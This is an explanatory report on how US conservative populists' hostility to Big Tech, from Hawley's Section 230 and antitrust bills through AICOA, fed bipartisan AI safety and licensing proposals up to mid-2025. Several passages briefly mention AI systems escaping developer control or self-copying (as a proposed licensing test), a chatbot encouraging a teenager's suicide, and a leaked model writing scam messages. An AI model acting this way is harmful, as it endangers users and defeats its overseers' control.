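# Conservative Populist Hostility to Big Tech as a Base for AI Safety Legislation in the United States

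## Conservative populism and Big Tech before AI, 2017–2022

Conservative populists in the United States are politicians and commentators on the right who see both large corporations and government as a threat to ordinary people. Their main corporate target is Big Tech, the largest technology companies. The term chiefly refers to Google, Meta (Facebook until 2021), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and recently also to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2023, several populist Republicans have joined Democrats on AI safety legislation, meaning laws to reduce severe harm from the most capable AI systems, including harm from a system acting against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Some of these bills would require testing, some would require a government license, and some would make developers pay for damage. Populist support for the bills grew out of hostility to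 search engines and social media companies that began around 2017 and had been fully tested in Congress before ChatGPT became a political subject.

### Four Republican groups

The Dispatch, a conservative magazine, divides Donald Trump's second-term coalition on AI into traditional Republicans who dislike regulation, hawks who want to compete with China, populists who worry about jobs and social effects, and the Silicon Valley figures building the models.

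The leading populist in Congress is Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri since 2019. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes his camp as worried about displaced workers, families and children, and vast power held by a small elite that answers to nobody. The camp's best-known voices outside Congress include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The opposing camp is the tech right, made up of investors, founders and officials aligned with Trump who want AI built fast with few rules. Its leading figure in government is David Sacks, the investor whom Trump made White House "AI czar". Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also lists Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel.

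Free-market conservatives reach a similar position because they generally dislike regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is the most important of them here because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), pushed to put a moratorium on state AI rules into spending bills. China hawks, including Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, judge technology policy by how it affects competition with China. Opponents of AI rules often borrow their argument. The Texas Tribune (2025) quoted the head of a tech-aligned group who defended the moratorium by saying that the country is in a race with China.

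The groups overlap. Hawley has proposed limits on AI collaboration with China, a cause associated with China hawks, and in 2022 Cruz spoke in favor of a bill to restrain the largest platforms because he thought it would curb censorship. Knowing a senator's group gives a fair idea of his instincts, but it isn't a reliable way to predict his vote on a particular bill.

### How a bill becomes law

When a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Most bills go no further, because the committee chair decides which ones get a vote. A bill that wins its committee vote goes onto the chamber's calendar. In the Senate, the majority leader controls which bills on the calendar reach the floor.

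On the floor, senators can keep debate going unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, a step called cloture. A minority of 41 can therefore stop most legislation, and party leaders treat 60 as the number of votes a bill really needs to pass. For example, the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) shows that a bill on European energy security failed on January 13, 2022, despite a vote of 55 to 44 in favor. Some budget bills can avoid the rule through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority but limits the contents to spending and revenue.

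Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. A Congress lasts two years, and unfinished bills expire when it ends. Sponsors short on time try to attach their bills to a spending package that has to pass.

### Hawley against the platforms, 2017–2021

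As attorney general of Missouri, Hawley had his office subpoena Google on November 13, 2017 (Vanian, *Google Is Being Investigated By Missouri Attorney General*, 2017). According to SiliconANGLE's *Missouri attorney general begins investigation into Google’s business practices* (2017), he was investigating how the company collected and used information about its users, whether it took content from competitors' websites, and whether it favored its own services in search results. None of these practices concerned the treatment of conservatives. He relied on the state's antitrust laws and the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, its main consumer-protection statute.

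Hawley was already running for the Senate, and reporters asked whether the campaign had influenced the investigation. According to the Southeast Missourian, he answered that the goal was to protect the people of Missouri. In *An ambitious AG, a disgruntled competitor, and the contrived antitrust case*, the antitrust scholar Geoffrey Manne (2017) described the investigation as "political opportunism bolstered by economic illiteracy". The timing fits Manne's reading, but Hawley kept pursuing the issue for years after he won the seat, which is hard to explain if he took it up only to get elected.

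In the Senate, censorship became the main complaint, and its natural target was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects the service from liability for removing material in good faith. Hawley argued that Congress had given this protection in exchange for open political debate and that the companies had broken the bargain. The U.S. Senate's *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019), which he introduced that June, would have removed the protection from any company with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide, or $500 million in annual revenue, unless the company held a certificate of political neutrality from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency.

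To be certified, the company had to prove "by clear and convincing evidence" that it had not moderated in a politically biased way over the previous two years. Bias included any practice that disproportionately restricted one viewpoint, with an exception for business necessity. It also included a single employee's decision made with partisan intent, unless the company disclosed the episode and disciplined the employee. Approval required one vote more than a majority of the commissioners, or four votes on a full commission of five, and the certificate lasted two years. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2019), in *Senator Hawley Introduces Legislation to Amend Section 230 Immunity*, described this process as an external audit, though the bill's text has the commission itself make the judgment.

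TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning policy group, objected that internet services would in effect need a government license. The comparison is a good one, because a conservative Republican was proposing that a federal agency examine large technology companies in advance, with the burden of proof on the company and an approval that expired. Licensing of AI developers would have the same features but apply a different test.

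The bill had no cosponsor (a member who formally signs on to another member's bill) and saw no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019). Senator Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who helped write Section 230, said in a thread that it would turn the government into "Speech Police", and the libertarian magazine Reason reproduced the thread with approval in *Almost No One Digs Josh Hawley's Internet Censorship Proposal, Thank Goodness*. Some Democrats did want to rethink Section 230, but they wanted the platforms to remove more content. According to Next TV's *Hawley Bill Takes Big Bite Out of Big Tech's Sec. 230 Shield*, they were worried about election meddling and hate speech, and mostly dismissed the charge of bias against conservatives.

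Hawley's next bills targeted the companies' size. The Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act, of April 12, 2021, would have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. It would also have let the FTC designate "dominant digital firms" and forbid them to buy potential competitors, and made companies that lost federal antitrust suits give up their profits from the illegal conduct. The Bust Up Big Tech Act followed a week later. *Senator Hawley Introduces the Bust Up Big Tech Act* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2021) gave Amazon as the example. Under the bill, Amazon could no longer sell its own goods alongside other sellers' on its marketplace, or own both that marketplace and a dominant cloud-computing business. State attorneys general and private citizens could sue to enforce the rules.

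Axios' *Hawley unveils "trust-busting" plan* (2021) said that the first of these bills would fit on the agenda of Elizabeth Warren or Bernie Sanders, and that Republican anger at "censorship" and "woke corporations" had pulled part of the party away from big business.

In May 2021 Hawley published *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, which supplied a theory for all this. A *Wired* review, reprinted by History News Network, describes its central idea, "corporate liberalism", as an arrangement, about a century old and common to both parties, in which big business and the state together deprive ordinary people of self-government. The book's hero is Theodore Roosevelt, and it presents today's technology executives as heirs of the railroad and oil magnates he fought. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that Google and Facebook compete with each other and so are not monopolies, and that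 the book's history was too simple. American Compass, a think tank friendly to the populists, also found the book weak on present-day monopoly policy but called it a landmark political statement. The book seems best read as a political statement, and it is much less useful than the bills as a guide to what Congress should enact.

### Four grievances

Populist speeches combine several complaints. In his statement on the Bust Up Big Tech Act, Hawley accuses Google and Amazon, in a single sentence, of censoring opinions and shutting out competitors. Addressing these complaints would require different laws, only some of which have much to do with AI safety.

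The complaint that platforms censor conservatives leads to rules about content, either a duty of neutrality or legal protection that depends on neutrality, as in the 2019 bill. Applied to AI, it leads to rules about the political slant of a chatbot's answers, which would not prevent the chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

The remedy for market power is antitrust law, which includes merger bans, breakups and limits on how a platform treats the businesses that depend on it. Such laws change ownership and might weaken the companies that lobby against safety rules. But a small developer can also build a dangerous model, and more competition could lead developers to spend less time on testing.

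Of the conservative grievances against Big Tech, harm to children is the closest to a product safety concern. The remedies for it are age limits, duties of careful design, and liability that lets families sue. It was also the first grievance on which Hawley found Democratic partners. In March 2019, he and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed to extend online privacy protection to young teenagers and ban advertising targeted at children. Hawley raised harm to children again when he later argued for regulating AI.

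Resentment of a cultural elite is harder to turn into a statute. The Federalist's *Josh Hawley Takes On The Tyranny Of Big Tech* (2021) quotes Hawley's book as saying that the republic has never been "more managed by an elite than it is today." A voter who feels this way may welcome any law that takes decisions away from technology executives but may object to giving those decisions to federal experts. Hawley's own theory treats big government as complicit with big business, yet the 2019 bill and both 2021 bills gave the FTC new work. Enforcement by state attorneys general and private lawsuits fits the theory better because it needs no new regulator.

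### The breach after January 6, 2021

Hawley had lost most of his Democratic partners by the time he introduced the antitrust bills. He and Cruz had led about ten other senators in challenging the results of the 2020 presidential election, and on January 6, 2021, he greeted protesters outside the Capitol with a raised fist, as WISH-TV's *Republicans recoil from Missouri Sen. Hawley after siege* recounts. A mob broke into the building soon afterward, but Hawley still voted to reject electoral votes for Joe Biden. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, until then among the Democrats most willing to work with Republicans, called for both men to resign. When The Daily Beast asked whether Coons would work with them, his spokesperson pointed to that call. Simon & Schuster dropped Hawley's book, and the conservative publisher Regnery released it.

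The effect on legislation was clear that spring. *Senator Josh Hawley Joins Growing Number in Congress Proposing Sweeping Antitrust Reform*, by the law firm White & Case, found that Hawley's trust-busting bill resembled proposals by prominent Democrats, including Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Yet the Washington Examiner's *Democrats shun Hawley Big Tech reforms that include many of their proposals* reported that neither of his two bills had attracted any support from either party. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told the paper that he no longer paid attention to what Hawley said. William Kovacic, a former Republican chairman of the FTC, called Hawley "radioactive" but thought he could still be useful in "a subsidiary role".

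Kovacic turned out to be right fairly quickly. In October 2021 Hawley joined an antitrust bill led by Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. In June 2022 he joined Mark Warner, Richard Blumenthal and Klobuchar, all Democrats, on a bill to let people move their data between social networks (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Colleagues Join Warner in Reintroducing Bipartisan Bill to Encourage Competition*, 2022). So the breach kept him from leading legislation for about two years, but other senators still accepted him as a cosponsor. He later regained the lead through his work on AI. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes him as having rekindled the old alliances.

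### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), which Hawley co-sponsored in October 2021, was the furthest-reaching product of the cross-party alliance and is the best test of what it could do. The bill came out of a 16-month House investigation of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple. In *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, a legal analysis for the Congressional Research Service, Sykes (2022) explains how it would have worked. The May 2022 version covered platforms that had at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States and that other businesses depended on to reach their customers. The platform's owner also had to have sales or a market value above $550 billion, or a billion users worldwide.

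The bill would have prohibited ten kinds of conduct on such platforms. For three of them, including favoring the platform's own products over rivals' products, the government would have had to show material harm to competition. For the other seven, such as misusing business users' data, harm would have been presumed unless the company disproved it. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general could all have enforced the law.

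On January 20, 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved AICOA by 16 votes to 6. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office lists Hawley and four other Republicans, including Lindsey Graham and John Kennedy, as cosponsors alongside Democrats such as Dick Durbin, Blumenthal and Cory Booker. The bill reached the Senate calendar on March 2. LegiScan's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* records no later action.

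Much of the damage to the bill came from a clause that barred a platform from enforcing its terms of service in a discriminatory way that materially harmed competition. Cruz told the committee that the bill would help with "the problem of censorship". At the same meeting, Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, feared that it would hamper efforts against hate speech and misinformation. Many commentators doubted that courts would apply the clause to content moderation, and Sykes considered the question open. In June four Democratic senators, Brian Schatz, Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Baldwin, asked Klobuchar to add a paragraph stating that the clause did not cover moderation, which they called "a simple addition" (Senate Democrats 2022). The change was politically difficult because it would have removed what some Republicans liked about the bill. When the House Judiciary Committee voted down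 a similar amendment to its own version in 2021, Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, argued that platforms would use such wording to discriminate against conservatives.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, never brought AICOA to the floor, and accounts differ on why. He said publicly that he supported the bill, but in August 2022 he told private donors that it lacked 60 votes, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2022). Don't Break What Works (2022), an industry campaign against the bill, also said the sponsors had never secured 60 votes, and cited concerns about national security, privacy and prices. The sponsors disagreed, and Grassley counted more than 20 Republicans ready to vote yes, according to TIME's *Schumer Kills Bills Big Tech Feared Most* (2022). The American Prospect (2023), a progressive magazine, blamed Schumer for siding with an industry that had spent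 $277 million lobbying against a bill that 76 percent of respondents supported in one poll.

Without a roll call, nobody can settle which count was right. Democrats and their allies held 50 seats. If Grassley had his 20 Republicans, the bill would have failed only if at least eleven Democrats opposed it, and at least five had publicly raised concerns: Padilla and the four who signed the June letter. Either Grassley's count was too high, which is common when senators don't expect to have to keep their promises, or a good many Democrats were privately glad to avoid the vote. TIME's reporting gives some support to the second explanation, because its congressional sources suspected that industry advertising had frightened Democrats who faced reelection. It also says Schumer blamed the objections of Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, while McConnell told his own senators the opposite.

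The $1.7 trillion spending package of December 2022 was the last chance to pass AICOA and its companion, the Open App Markets Act, which would have made Apple and Google open their phones to rival app stores. The package included neither bill, but it did include three smaller antitrust measures. One raised the fees that companies pay for merger reviews, another made merging companies disclose subsidies from foreign adversaries, and a third stopped companies from moving antitrust suits by state attorneys general to friendlier courts. A retroactive provision in the third measure, which could have affected a Texas case against Google, was dropped after California Democrats objected. The two federal antitrust agencies also received an extra $85 million. These changes strengthened enforcement but left the rules on the platforms' conduct unchanged.

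### Expectations for AI at the start of 2023

On this record, AI bills could be expected to get hearings, sponsors from both parties, and perhaps a comfortable committee vote, but they were unlikely to become law. Hawley's solo bills had died without a hearing, and the bill that did advance had a Democratic lead sponsor and a senior Republican cosponsor. Hawley supported that bill, AICOA, throughout, but it failed in 2022 because a Democratic leader would not schedule it. An AI bill could fail the same way even if every populist in the Senate supported it.

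There were reasons to be more hopeful about AI safety legislation. AICOA failed partly because of a disagreement about speech, which a law on dangerous AI capabilities could avoid, since neither party has a constituency that favors AI systems escaping their operators' control. The measures that did pass suggest that Congress could also enact narrow provisions by attaching them to a must-pass bill. However, the industry had already found that national security objections appeal to Republicans, and the comparison with China would be far easier to make for AI. One failed bill is also weak evidence for any forecast.

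Grassley and Klobuchar reintroduced AICOA on June 10, 2026. Hawley cosponsored it again, but he and Grassley were the only Republicans on the bill at its introduction, compared with six on the 2022 version. Populist groups such as the Article III Project and the American Principles Project endorsed it, as did the Teamsters and Public Citizen. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices*, the new text does not give federal agencies or state attorneys general any authority to dictate AI development.

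## The Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework, 2023–2024

Hawley regained a leading role through a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. In 2023 he was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party, and Richard Blumenthal was its chair. They questioned AI executives, rebuked Meta over a leaked model, and published a plan for a federal licensing body, whose permission developers of advanced AI would need before building or releasing a model. They also introduced a short bill to help people sue over AI-generated content. Neither proposal became law.

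### The May 2023 hearing

The subcommittee held the first of its AI hearings on May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice with AI. The main witness, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, asked for regulation. He suggested licensing and testing for models above a certain level of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

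John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed the witnesses for specific rules. Altman proposed safety tests that a model must pass before release, audits by outside experts, and an agency that could grant and withdraw licenses. One of the tests would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law should cover, Altman said the easiest rule would be to cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. He preferred a rule based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, but thought it would be harder to write.

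Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, liked the idea. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license and said an agency should be able to put an AI company out of business by revoking its license. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for risky uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies.

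Hawley was more doubtful, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and suggested that Congress could create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit would be powerful enough.

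Hawley listed the dangers as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. Most of these carried over from his complaints about search engines and social media, and he cited Google's influence on undecided voters in one of his questions. He did not list loss of control, although Altman had just described a test for it. Hawley also asked all three witnesses about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. None of them wanted to halt all such training. Blumenthal opposed a pause too, because foreign adversaries would keep working.

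### The LLaMA letter

Three weeks later the senators turned to Meta, a company that populists already disliked. In February 2023, Meta had released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days someone posted the whole model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anybody could download it. In a June 6 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley and Blumenthal argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment (Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

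The senators said that LLaMA would write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while ChatGPT would refuse. They also stressed that a company can correct a model it runs on its own servers, but a leaked model stays available to criminals permanently. They asked Meta how it had chosen the researchers, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had any policy for withholding a model that was too capable. The last question was close to those raised in later bills on the most capable models and had little to do with censorship or monopoly.

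In the letter, the senators also gave two arguments for openness. They wrote that outside experts can find and fix flaws in a public model, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms".

On June 7, about three weeks after warning that regulators get captured, Hawley issued a set of principles for AI legislation. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, from his Senate office, lists among them that companies working on generative models should need a license. Supporting licensing is compatible with his warning if Congress can design a regulator that resists capture, which was an aim of the September framework.

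### The September 2023 framework

Blumenthal and Hawley released their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act in early September 2023. It is a one-page outline in five parts, with no statutory language. In *A bi-partisan US AI Act*, Al-Masud quotes Hawley as saying that the framework's principles "should form the backbone" of AI regulation.

The first part of the framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would create an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, controlling the data it used, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would also track AI's economic effects, including those on employment.

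Two provisions in this part addressed Hawley's worry about capture. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would apply to the body's staff, to limit movement between the regulator and the industry. Congress would also consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules, so that a passive federal regulator could not block every case. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, had warned in May that companies' scientists would "run circles around" a regulator without enough money and expertise. The two provisions would help against capture, but they don't solve that problem, and the framework did not include a budget.

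The second part dealt with liability. Both the oversight body and private citizens could sue a company whose systems violated privacy or civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. It would also ban certain harms, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

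The third part called for export controls, sanctions and other limits on the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, as well as to countries that commit gross human rights violations. This was a sensible way to appeal to China hawks, because it put limits they wanted into a regulatory bill. But the limits were hard to reconcile with open release, since a developer that posts a model for public download cannot keep it from Chinese users. The framework did not say whether such a release would count as a transfer.

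The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential facts about their training data and about the accuracy, limits and safety of their models. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate the models. Companies would have to label deepfakes and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

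The last part covered consumers and children. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to notify the people affected and let them ask for a human review. The outline called these measures "safety brakes", though they were mostly consumer rights rather than ways to shut down a dangerous system. People would also control the use of their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face "strict limits".

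### What the framework left open

The outline did not define what made a model "sophisticated." It gave no compute threshold or list of dangerous abilities, although Altman had suggested both kinds of test in May. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, observed that a licensing system would first need definitions of its key elements.

The outline also left unclear when a developer would need a license. It required testing before deployment but did not specify whether a company could train a model without a license. This omission is serious for models that might escape or be stolen, because the danger can begin before release. The outline set no standard for refusing a license and did not name the risks that tests should cover. A regulator could have read it as a mandate to test for loss of control, or could have focused entirely on biased hiring software.

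The outline's liability provisions also left open whether an injured person would have to prove carelessness or only that the system caused the harm. The outline did not address preemption, the question of whether federal rules would override state laws on the same subject.

Some vagueness is normal in an outline, and it helped Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a populist Republican, agree. It also makes the framework weak evidence of support for any particular licensing law, because a senator could praise it without deciding which companies would need a license or on what terms.

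On September 12 the subcommittee held a hearing on the plan. The witnesses were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

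### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced one piece of the plan as a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), on June 14, 2023. The Senate had sent it to the Commerce Committee.

Section 230 shields a social network from liability for a lie that a user posts. But when a chatbot invents a lie about a real person, the company's own system produces the words, so the company is arguably their author. At the May hearing, Marcus had distinguished between "reproducing content and generating content", and Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection. OpenAI's position did not bind the courts, however, and Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers had questioned whether AI output would qualify. The sponsors wanted to settle the question by statute.

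The bill's wording went further than the theory required. According to Tech Policy Press, it would have removed the protection whenever the conduct behind a claim involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. If someone made a fake nude image of a neighbor with one company's software and posted it on another company's social network, the neighbor could argue that a claim against the network also involved the use of generative AI, even though the network did not make the image. Victims of deepfakes might welcome that result, but it would change the law for ordinary platforms, which a bill about AI developers did not need to do.

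The bill was also narrower than Hawley's May proposal. It removed a defense but created no new right to sue, so victims would still have needed a claim under existing law.

A broad coalition opposed the Section 230 bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a letter that TechFreedom, which had also fought Hawley's 2019 bill, organized to Senate leaders. The signers included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative small-government group, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They argued that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation. Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* adds the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, to the list.

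On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected. Hawley said in his speech that technology companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like" and that his bill would break up "the Big Government, Big Tech cartel" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). He was using an old grievance to win support for a liability bill that had no rule about censorship.

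Cruz objected even though he shared that grievance. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which is hostile to both men, expressed surprise that he, of all senators, had defended Section 230. It called most of his reasoning misleading but conceded that he had made a few good points. Anger at the platforms had led Cruz to support AICOA, the 2022 antitrust bill, but not new lawsuits against AI companies.

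The episode doesn't show how many senators agreed with him, because one objection would have stopped the bill even if the other 99 had favored it. Senators often make such requests to get an opponent to object in public. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the June referral as the bill's last action, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

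Free-market conservatives objected to licensing, as did open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Both groups feared that rules written in the name of safety would protect established companies from competitors, an objection that populists could also find persuasive.

The argument is partly that an audit, a testing program and a legal department cost a small company far more, relative to its income, than they cost Microsoft. The regulator would also need expert advice, and most of the experts work for the companies with the best models. Those companies could steer the tests toward their own methods. At the May hearing, Marcus warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Altman himself called the burden on smaller companies a danger, and Blumenthal said that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger".

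Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied this reasoning to open models after the letter to Meta. In remarks that appear in R Street's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, he told VentureBeat that officials find open-source software hard to control and that its commercial rivals would like it to disappear. He called the letter a threat and an example of "the politics of intimidation". Thierer spoke three months before the framework came out, but a license would give officials a much stronger tool than a letter.

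A high threshold would answer part of the objection. Altman testified that only a few companies would have the resources to train the leading models. A law covering only those models would impose costs mainly on already large companies and shut out few realistic competitors. The framework had no such threshold, and it extended to facial recognition, where a company can compete with far less computing power. So the objection is quite strong against the 2023 text, but weaker against licensing in general.

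Open models are harder to fit into a licensing system, even with a good threshold. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Licensing strict enough to control the most dangerous models would therefore have to forbid some open releases. Better drafting cannot remove that restriction, so supporters of licensing need to defend it.

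The populist reply is that large companies must answer to someone. Marcus described the industry's preferred plan as "Trust us", and asked why anyone should when so much money was at stake. In Hawley's version, companies would answer to the courts. A few months after Cruz's objection, he said that parents and others harmed by AI should "have their day in court" just as they could against any other company (Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans’ Right to Protect Themselves*).

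This is a good reason to reject special immunity, but it is an incomplete argument for licensing, because lawsuits also hold companies accountable and do not require a government gatekeeper. The case for a license depends on the kind of harm. Courts can compensate the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, though the money may be inadequate. They can do much less after an AI-assisted epidemic, because the damages might exceed what any developer could pay. For harms on that scale, licensing has the advantage of applying before the harm occurs, provided that the regulator knows what to test.

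Someone who thinks Google and Microsoft are too powerful may support licensing because a regulator could refuse those companies a license, or oppose it for fear that the companies would end up running the regulator. The LLaMA case is especially confusing for such a person, because Meta was the company accused of recklessness, while the senators preferred the approach of OpenAI, a partner of Microsoft. Hostility to the companies makes a voter suspicious of voluntary promises, but support for licensing also requires some confidence in government, which populists often lack.

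### The 2024 hearing and the Republican platform

On September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside the industry: Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. It was the panel's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

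Their testimony was closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than Hawley's 2023 list was. William Saunders told the senators that companies were raising billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). TechTarget reported that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about such systems by itself. He asked for testing before and after deployment, a duty to share the results, and protection for whistleblowers. These requests overlapped with the framework's conditions for a license and came from someone with no obvious interest in protecting OpenAI from competition.

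Harris described the industry's public support for regulation as misleading. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* reports him saying that while the companies asked for rules, their lobbyists worked toward "killing or hobbling every piece of legislation related to AI". If he was right, the incumbent-protection argument needs some adjustment, because companies that valued licensing as protection would presumably lobby for it. They might also, however, oppose every bill until they found one that suited them.

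In its national platform, adopted in July 2024, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. It also promised to support AI development based on free speech and human flourishing. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, but it did not make them obtain a license. Despite conservative hostility to Big Tech, the party was campaigning against a rule much milder than the licensing requirement Hawley had proposed ten months earlier.

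### Why no licensing law followed

Congress never voted on the licensing framework because Hawley and Blumenthal did not turn it into a bill. Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but none appeared during the 118th Congress. To write one, the senators would have had to choose a threshold for licensing, decide how to treat open models, and give a new agency money and powers, and each choice would have lost them supporters.

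Hawley and Blumenthal also worked from a subcommittee with limited authority. It could call witnesses, but even their short bill on Section 230 went to the Commerce Committee, where a rival group had its own plan. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, introduced S. 3312, a bill on AI innovation and accountability, with Amy Klobuchar and four others, as the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* shows. Klobuchar had been Hawley's partner on antitrust, so even senators used to working with him had another bipartisan option. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was running a separate series of closed-door forums with technology executives and others, which opened the day after the September 2023 hearing, according to Kramer Levin's *US Senate Holds Hearing on Bipartisan AI Framework*.

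A licensing bill would have struggled to get enough votes in any case. Democrats and their allies held 51 Senate seats, so it would have needed at least nine Republicans to end debate, even with every Democrat in favor. Hawley and Graham had endorsed licensing in public, but Kennedy, another cosponsor of AICOA, had told Marcus that he was not sure he agreed even with a safety review before release. Republicans also controlled the House. Hawley and Blumenthal finally introduced a bill on the most advanced models in September 2025, and they built it around federal testing.

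## The defeat of the ban on state AI laws, January–July 2025

Before that bill appeared, the main fight over AI in Congress was about state law. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on July 1. The vote was the populists' most visible victory yet over the technology industry, although only a handful of Republican senators had opposed the clause before it was clear that it would fail.

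### The tech right enters government

At Trump's inauguration on January 20, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk had some of the most exclusive seats (Associated Press, *Donald Trump, a Populist President, Flanked by Tech Billionaires*, 2025). Steve Bannon cast this as a victory, calling the executives' attendance an "official surrender" (Bartash and Fayeulle, *Bannon says tech billionaires have 'surrendered' to Trump*, 2025).

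Bannon was less relaxed in an interview with Inskeep (2025), *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*. He called the executives "oligarchs" and accused them of "techno-feudalism", meaning that they do not believe in self-government. He was also fighting Musk over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad, and Trump had taken Musk's side. Yet Bannon credited Musk with helping to win the election and hoped he would shrink federal agencies.

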